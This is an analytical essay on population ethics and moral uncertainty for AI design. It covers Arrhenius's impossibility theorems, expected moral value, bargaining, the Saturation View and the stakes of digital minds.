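The proof doesn't assume that "better than" is transitive, or that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its outcome. Arrhenius thinks any plausible morality must leave an agent something permissible to do, so he concludes that one of the conditions is false. Someone could instead hold that such cases are beyond the scope of moral theory, and that none of the four acts is right or wrong. Arrhenius answers by adding a fifth option in which everyone has a terrible life. Choosing it is clearly wrong, but a theory that doesn't classify the other four acts as right or wrong doesn't classify this one either.

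An agent with an incomplete ranking can do better than that. Suppose it treats the ten people at 100 as incomparable with the other three populations, and counts any option as permissible unless a better one is available. It may then choose either the ten at 100 or the thousand at 4. This violates the choice version of Dominance Addition, because choosing the mixed population is wrong and choosing the ten is not. The violation seems fairly harmless, since choosing the mixed population is wrong only because a better option is available. Arrhenius grants that Dominance Addition is questionable, and that its choice version may not be sensitive enough to context. He replaces it with weaker conditions and proves another impossibility theorem, so the agent has to give up another condition in that case.

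Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* reaches a similar result for a wide class of choice rules. Path Independence requires that splitting the options into batches, narrowing down each batch and then choosing among the remaining options gives the same result as considering all the options at once. Under this requirement, the judgments behind the mere addition paradox still lead to the repugnant conclusion. The rules that meet the requirement are exactly those that permit an option if it ranks first in at least one of a given set of complete rankings. An AI that kept several axiologies and permitted whatever was best on any of them would therefore face the paradox. Dropping Path Independence avoids this result, but may let whoever controls the order of the options manipulate the choice.

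### Favourite theories and expected moral value

An agent with probabilities over complete rankings has more information to act on. Under one of Eckersley's rules, it takes the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Suppose it has 25% confidence in each of the four rankings from the earlier example and must choose among the four populations in the original cycle. The thousand people at 3 are best on the total view, the ten at 100 on the average view, and the mixed population on the view that favours the happiest single person. No option leads, so the agent asks for supervision. Under another of his rules, the agent samples from the actions that are likely enough to be best. It could then select the mixed population, which ranks below the thousand at 3 on both the total and the average view.

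A simpler rule is for an agent to follow its favourite theory, the one it has the most confidence in. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, object that an agent with 10% confidence in its favourite could choose an option that it is 90% sure is much worse. The result also depends on how the agent counts theories. An agent with 60% confidence in the average view and 40% in the total view would follow the average view, but if it counted the average view as three separate variants with 20% each, it would follow the total view.

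Greaves and Ord concentrate on expected moral value instead. The agent multiplies an option's value on each theory by its confidence in that theory, and adds up the results. This takes account of how much is at stake on each theory as well as how likely the theory is. In their example, population A has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, and B has 16 people with an average of 25. The totals are 200 and 400. With confidence split evenly between the total and average views, B's advantage is

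½ × (400 − 200) + ½ × (25 − 50) = 87.5.

But neither view specifies how a unit of average welfare compares with a unit of total welfare. Greaves and Ord point out that one could just as well write the averages as 50 million and 25 million, and then A wins easily. Multiplying the averages by any number above 8 reverses the result.

They describe several ways to set the exchange rate:

- **By content.** If two theories agree about some set of cases, one can match their units there. This works well for the total view and a view on which only present people count, since both value benefits to present people. It works badly for the total and average views, which agree only when population size is fixed. Matching them at A's size multiplies the averages by 4, so B wins. Matching them at B's size multiplies the averages by 16, so A wins.
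- **By structure.** One can give every theory the same range or variance of values. If the range covers only A and B, each theory has the same amount at stake, and confidence alone decides.
- **By a universal scale.** Each theory may come in many versions that differ only in how much they take to be at stake, and the agent spreads its confidence over these too.

Some philosophers think that none of these works and that the comparison is meaningless. In that case expected moral value is undefined.

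### Large populations

Even with a fixed exchange rate between the two views, the total view can decide the outcome if a population is large enough. Suppose the agent uses the original units, but its confidence in the total view falls to 1%, with 99% on the average view. If B's average stays at 25 while its population grows to *n*, B's advantage is 0.01 × (25*n* − 200) − 0.99 × 25, which is positive once B has more than 107 people. Multiplying the averages by a million only raises the threshold to about 99 million people.

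Greaves and Ord show that, for any fixed exchange rate between the views and any confidence in the total view above zero, a large enough population makes expected moral value agree with the total view in the kinds of case they study. The total view "overpowers" its rivals because the ratio of its stakes to theirs grows without limit as the population grows. For example, adding a given below-average life always adds the same amount of value on the total view, but it lowers the average less in a larger population. So an agent uncertain between these two views follows the average view in small populations and the total view in large ones, which is the opposite of what Ng's compromise theory was designed to do.

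They also estimate whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion new people per century, and that everyone alive could cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The total view then favours the sacrifice by 99 times as much as a view that counts only present people opposes it. About 1% as much confidence in the total view is enough to carry the decision. For settling 100,000 planets, their assumptions give a ratio of 100 million. Both figures match the theories by content, and with structural methods the result is much less clear. (Digital minds would be another source of very large populations.)

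Strictly speaking, the theory that comes to dominate is a critical-level view. An agent with 40% confidence in the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10 acts as if it had 50% confidence in a view with a critical level of 2. It would welcome any number of lives at welfare 3, but it would come to oppose adding lives at welfare 1. This leads to what Greaves and Ord call the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion. For any population, however good, the agent ranks some much larger population higher, even though every life in the larger one is barely above the effective critical level. If most of the agent's confidence in critical-level views is in the total view, those lives are barely worth living.

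Greaves and Ord compare two cases to judge whether this refutes the method. Insuring a house against an unlikely fire is sensible, but handing a wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward by magic is not, even though a large enough promise would make the expected value positive. They think that extinction and space settlement resemble the insurance case, because an honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views at least about 1% confidence. The repugnant result resembles the stranger's offer more closely, since it follows from *any* confidence above zero. They take this as a reason to modify expected moral value for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, but not to abandon it. They accept that some readers will reasonably reject the whole method.

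The distinction helps with the practical cases but not with the repugnant conclusion. Ignoring theories below some probability would stop the mugger, but an agent with 1% or even 30% confidence in the total view would still reach the repugnant conclusion.

### The complete ranking returns

An agent that maximises expected moral value again has a complete ranking of outcomes, which Greaves and Ord call its "effective axiology". If the agent's confidence in each moral theory and the exchange rate between theories are fixed, this ranking uses the same formula as the blend of total and average welfare that Eckersley rejected. The impossibility theorems also apply to this ranking.

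A weighted mixture of theories can violate more conditions than any of the theories it combines. In Arrhenius's second theorem, the total view violates only Quality and the average view only Dominance Addition, but a mixture with 1% weight on the total view and 99% on the average view violates both. For any excellent population, a large enough population at welfare 1 scores higher, which violates Quality. Replacing ten people at 100 with the same ten at 101 plus 990 others at 1 lowers the score by about 87, which violates Dominance Addition. Any other split between the two views also violates both conditions, though in different cases.

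The agent's uncertainty still affects its behavior when it can learn something, as in the off-switch game. Otherwise it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of its effective axiology. So Eckersley's proposal needs both uncertainty and a decision rule that doesn't average it away, such as his margin for asking a supervisor.

### Parliaments and bargaining

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt studied a version based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. This version calculates each option's gain under each theory, relative to what would happen if negotiations failed. It raises each gain to the power of one's confidence in that theory, multiplies the results, and chooses the option with the highest product. Changing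 one theory's units multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the method doesn't need a way to convert between the theories' units.

Suppose that if talks over A and B fail, each side gets the option that is worse by its own standard. If lotteries are allowed, the bargain gives B a chance equal to the confidence in the total view. At 1% confidence, B gets a 1% chance however large its population is, so the total view doesn't dominate the decision. Bargaining also favours compromises. If there is a third option with 7 people at 45 and confidence is evenly split, the delegates choose it, even though B still has the highest expected moral value in the original units.

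Bargaining avoids having one complete ranking, but its choices depend on options that nobody would take, because those options can set the fallback. For example, a population of a hundred people at −10, which neither side wants, could be added to the original pair. If the fallback is still each side's worst option, it is now much lower, and the method chooses A with certainty instead of an even lottery between A and B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less likely to be dominated by improbable theories with huge stakes, but tentatively preferred expected moral value overall.

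### Implementations

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested such methods in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They trained agents in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, splitting each agent's confidence between moral theories such as utilitarianism and deontology. In one method, each theory had a voting budget in proportion to the agent's confidence in it, and a separate learner was trained to spend that budget. In the other, they rescaled the theories' values to equal variance before combining them. Uncertainty curbed some of the extreme behaviour that came from following a single theory. But the voting method could miss a good compromise, and with the variance method, adding an option that no theory favoured could change the decision.

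Large language models have no such explicit list of theories, so researchers have looked for a ranking in their answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. This is evidence that a nearly consistent ranking can emerge without anyone specifying it. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is complete, because the models had to pick one of the two outcomes. An even split of answers could mean that a model ranks the outcomes equally or that it has no ranking between them. Researchers could test this by slightly improving one outcome, which should make the model reliably choose it if the two were tied.

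The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a less formal approach. It recommends calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of a fixed framework, but gives no weights or formula for combining them. Claude should keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This would probably stop Claude from acting on an argument for the repugnant conclusion, but it doesn't settle which of the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems to give up, because all of them are supposed to be widely shared values.

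The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, and Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing to act. Refusing may not satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions, however. If it would leave the ten people at 100 in place while the other three populations were available, refusing would be wrong under those conditions, as would choosing any of the other three.

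## Defences of a fixed population theory, and the stakes with digital minds

Anyone who can say which of the theorems' conditions to drop may still have a complete ranking, and could in principle give it to an AI. The most popular condition to drop is Quality, which rules out the repugnant conclusion.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) uses the mere addition paradox to argue for the Repugnant Conclusion. His Benign Addition Principle is Dominance Addition with "better" in place of "at least as good". It implies that a population of ten people at welfare 101 and 990 at 1 is better than one of ten people at 100. Moving all thousand people to 3 is another improvement, because it raises the average and removes the inequality. This version doesn't need Inequality Aversion, the condition that looked weakest in the original cycle.

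In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö considers how each step affects the people who exist either way. In the first step, these people gain, and the people added are glad to be alive. In the later steps, the worse-off people gain more than the better-off people lose. When everyone moves to 3, for example, 990 people gain 1,980 points in total and ten people lose 980 in total.

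Huemer adds that the case against the repugnant conclusion rests on a bare intuition that several biases may distort, and that the theories built to avoid it have even stranger consequences. One suspected bias is that people can't grasp very large numbers. Mogensen (2022) reviews the evidence for this, including people's insensitivity to scale when they value public goods, and finds it unconvincing. Large numbers can't be the whole explanation, since someone who can easily imagine a thousand people may still prefer ten excellent lives to a thousand drab ones. Another suggestion is that people picture a life barely worth living as worse than it is. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the objection to the *very* repugnant conclusion, which the total view also implies and in which part of the population ranked as better is in agony.

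In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, a joint statement in *Utilitas*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that a theory can be minimally adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). According to Spears (2021), one of the signatories, some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but don't think it would matter much, and others think it makes no sense. Some readers complained that the statement offered no new arguments and relied on its signatories' authority. The statement shows that many experts would not rule out a theory for violating Quality. But it doesn't endorse the total view or any other, so it gives little support to a designer who wants to build one into an AI.

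### One false intuition

Arrhenius has raised the broader worry that if our most carefully considered moral beliefs contradict one another, perhaps no moral theory can be justified. Moberger (2024) replies with a lottery analogy in *Impossible Ethics*. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" is a very safe belief about each ticket, although the trillion beliefs can't all be true. People are still excellent judges of losing tickets, because they knew from the start that any one of these beliefs might be wrong. But if 1 + 1 = 2 turned out to contradict 2 + 2 = 4, nobody would understand what had gone wrong, and we would have to distrust arithmetic in general.

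Moberger thinks Arrhenius's conditions are more like the lottery beliefs. Total utilitarians reject some of them and average utilitarians reject others, so anyone who holds them all knows that one may be mistaken. The conditions also cover every possible population, and a principle that general can be false but nearly true, as Newton's mechanics is. An odd counterexample wouldn't undermine ordinary comparisons, such as one between Sweden today and Sweden during the Black Death. Moberger also points out that the free will problem consists of five plausible claims that can't all be true, and philosophers don't usually respond by abandoning their intuitions altogether.

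This is a good answer to the sceptic, but Eckersley isn't a sceptic. He claims that nobody knows enough to fix an objective *now*, and Moberger grants something close to that, that we can't be as confident in most philosophical positions as in well-established science. The odds are also much worse than in the lottery, since each condition in the four-step cycle has, on average, at least a 25% chance of being false. Knowing that one of four conditions is false is no reason to pick one and stake everything on it. Moberger also uses public disagreement as evidence that the conditions are open to doubt, which protects moral knowledge in general but doesn't entitle a designer to settle the dispute for everyone else.

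### The Saturation View

Someone may also find a better theory. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is one attempt, a draft that the philosopher William MacAskill published in April and is developing with Christian Tarsney. It begins with two worlds of the same size. In one, people lead excellent and very different lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. Most theories rank the world of copies higher, because raising everyone in the varied world to the top welfare level would improve it, and the result would have the same welfare levels as the world of copies. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. He compares the choice to one within a single life, between a wide range of wonderful experiences and the best moment repeated forever.

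The theory places possible experiences on a landscape, with similar ones close together. The toy version has nine kinds, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells hold experiences with substantial welfare, good or bad, and the central cell holds those with almost none. An outer experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally, while a central experience affects only the central cell.

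If a cell receives *x* units of positive welfare, its brightness is

*x* / (*x* + 1).

So 1 unit gives 0.5, 3 units give 0.75, 99 units give 0.99, and no amount gives 1. Negative welfare has a separate brightness with the same formula. The value of a world is its total positive brightness minus its total negative brightness.

Copies of one experience light at most six cells, so a world of copies is worth less than 6, while a varied world can light all nine and approach 9. A world of barely good experiences lights only the centre cell and is worth less than 1, however large it is. The repugnant conclusion is therefore false in this model. The upper limit also removes the incentive for long-shot gambles, since a one-in-a-million chance of even the best possible world is worth less than 0.00001.

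The view pays for this by giving up several of Arrhenius's conditions:

- **Dominance Addition** holds only if the original people's kinds of experience stay the same. Forethought restricts the principle favouring equality and a higher average in the same way.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority**, from the sixth theorem, fails near the ceiling. Lifting any fixed number of lives to excellence then adds almost nothing, so a slight gain for one person can outweigh it.
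- **Egalitarian Dominance** fails too. A million copies at welfare 10 are all better off than anyone in a varied million at 9, but the varied million is better on this view. This is a high price, because hardly anyone disputes Egalitarian Dominance.

Much depends on the assumption that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in a barely good form, and that the assumption gives the right results. The first argument doesn't apply to whole lives, since a life of great joy and great misery can also be barely worth living. He prefers to count experiences, and accepts a version of the repugnant conclusion in which the huge population has these "rollercoaster" lives. Counting whole lives would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones.

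### Cheap suffering and other objections

Because suffering saturates too, the view has what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem, which he considers part of the strongest argument against it. Suppose each of the nine cells already contains a trillion units of negative welfare, and the centre has no positive welfare. Doubling all the suffering lowers the value of the world by about 4.5 × 10^−12. Adding one barely good experience with welfare 0.001 raises it by about 0.001, so doing both is an improvement. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave a more extreme case, in which infinitely many people go from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person can eat an M&M.

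MacAskill replies that the alternatives are no better. If suffering counted without limit, a guarantee of enormous suffering could be better than a near-certain utopia with a minuscule chance of even more suffering. A theory has to accept conclusions like this, stop maximising expected value, or let additional suffering count for little in very bad worlds. He suggests putting the lower limit so far down that this happens only in astronomically bad worlds. His view seems to have softened since *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, where he called any meaningful lower limit implausible because it could justify adding vast harms for a small good.

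Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole approach. Cosmos, which funds and trains people building AI, agrees that a varied world is better than one of copies, but argues that variety matters because it is how people discover what is worth wanting. It cites John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living" and says no theorist can score lives in advance, because the people whose experience would test the scores haven't lived yet. A map calibrated to its author's intuitions will also give the results the author wants.

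MacAskill's draft already considers the idea that variety is only useful for exploring and learning, and he still finds the world of copies worse after allowing for that. His answer to the complaint about the map is weaker, since he says openly that the map's structure is meant to produce an attractive theory. The fact that the view avoids the repugnant conclusion is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

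MacAskill answered other critics in *The Saturation View*, a follow-up post published about two weeks after the draft. Elliott Thornley had objected that moving from copies to variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replied that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake accepts trades like this, and that a person who chooses a varied life also accepts some less good moments for the sake of the whole. The second reply will only persuade people who think the boundaries between persons don't matter much morally. MacAskill also offered a version of the theory that treats all suffering as one kind, in response to critics who doubted that varied tortures are worse than uniform ones.

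### Do the disputes affect decisions?

A designer might not need the right theory if every plausible theory recommends the same actions. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, suggest that this may be true of much climate policy. Their example is investment in the education and social status of girls and women in developing countries. This investment would improve lives now and lead some women to choose to have fewer children. If it also reduced the climate threat enough, more people would live good lives in the long run. Both total and average welfare would then rise, so the total and average views would both favour the policy.

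This only works if one option is best on every theory. A politician who has to weigh climate policy against health care also needs to know how much worse the second-best option is, and the theories disagree about that. Wild animals may be another exception, because their numbers respond to changing conditions more than their average welfare does.

Their other reply is that real choices involve limited populations, whereas the theorems allow populations of any size. Suppose the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size. On the total view, that function is the size itself. A policymaker could use the total view up to some enormous size, such as 10^80, and let the function level off beyond it. The repugnant conclusion would then be false, because above some size adding drab lives would no longer help. Arrhenius and colleagues use this construction to prove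 that a complete ranking can avoid the repugnant conclusion and, for populations within the limit, satisfy the other conditions of Arrhenius's 2000 theorem.

They also test it against an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the energy in the universe could support 10^58 simulated human lives. If an excellent life is worth a hundred barely good ones, any population of excellent lives smaller than 10^56 is worse than some population of barely good lives within that limit. Parfit's original example had ten billion people. So the limit removes the repugnant conclusion as Parfit stated it, but leaves trades that seem just as bad. This hardly matters for climate policy, which won't create 10^58 people, but it matters much more if AI makes populations of that size possible.

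### Digital minds

A digital mind would run on a computer and have welfare of its own. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. If they are, a future civilisation could search for the design that produces the most welfare from its resources, then make any number of exact copies. Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^38 simulated human lives per century. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more welfare from resources than humans do. They might, for example, need few resources to run, or think so fast that they fit many years of experience into one.

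On most theories, the best use of the universe is then to fill it with copies of one mind. People sometimes call this tiling the universe with hedonium, a name for whatever arrangement of matter produces the most happiness per unit of resources. The table compares such a future with two others, ignoring everyone who lived earlier:

| Future | Total welfare | Average welfare | Toy Saturation value |
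|---|---|---|---|
| 10^58 copies of one mind at 10 | 10^59 | 10 | Just under 6 |
| 10^58 minds at 9, split evenly among the eight outer kinds | 9 × 10^58 | 9 | Just under 9 |
| 10 billion humans at 100, all of one kind | 10^12 | 100 | Just under 4 |

(The copies belong to a kind in the middle of one side of the grid, and the humans to a kind in a corner, which touches fewer cells.)

Each view ranks a different future first, and choosing the wrong one can forfeit most of the available value. If the total view is right, choosing the ten billion humans forfeits all but 10^−47 of that value. If the average view is right, choosing the copies forfeits 90%. If the Saturation View is right, choosing the copies forfeits a third in the toy model, but almost everything in the full theory, given MacAskill's view that a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. The varied future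 does well on both the total and Saturation views, provided that variety lowers each mind's welfare by only a tenth.

Greaves and Ord's large-population result implies that an agent that maximises expected moral value would probably side with the total view here. But a critical-level view may count the same future as terrible. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of digital minds that run for a single task and then shut down. If each has a lifetime welfare of 1 and the critical level is 5, then creating 10^58 of them is a catastrophe on the critical-level view.

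The *Better Futures* essays argue that most of the value of the future is easy to lose. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, an ideal civilisation that fills the Milky Way achieves only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Theories that put an upper limit on value can be just as demanding. Suppose a theory applies the same limit to good and bad separately, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the limit. Then a civilisation across 10^22 stars loses half of the maximum if it uses even one star's resources to produce suffering.

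The essays also model the future's value as a product of independent factors, which might include population size, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. With five factors drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, while the best feasible future scores about 0.48. MacAskill personally puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, and the expected value of the future if it survives below 10% of the best feasible. If those figures were exact, eliminating every risk to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible value, and making the surviving future ideal would gain 72%. These numbers are illustrations, and MacAskill concedes that how to improve the long-run future is less clear than how to help humanity survive.

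He thinks committing to a particular vision of the future today would be a great mistake, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should build in the best available theory. He recommends aiming for a society that can still work out what is best, with many moral views represented and many futures open. There may be a deadline for this, because whoever first settles other star systems might keep them permanently.
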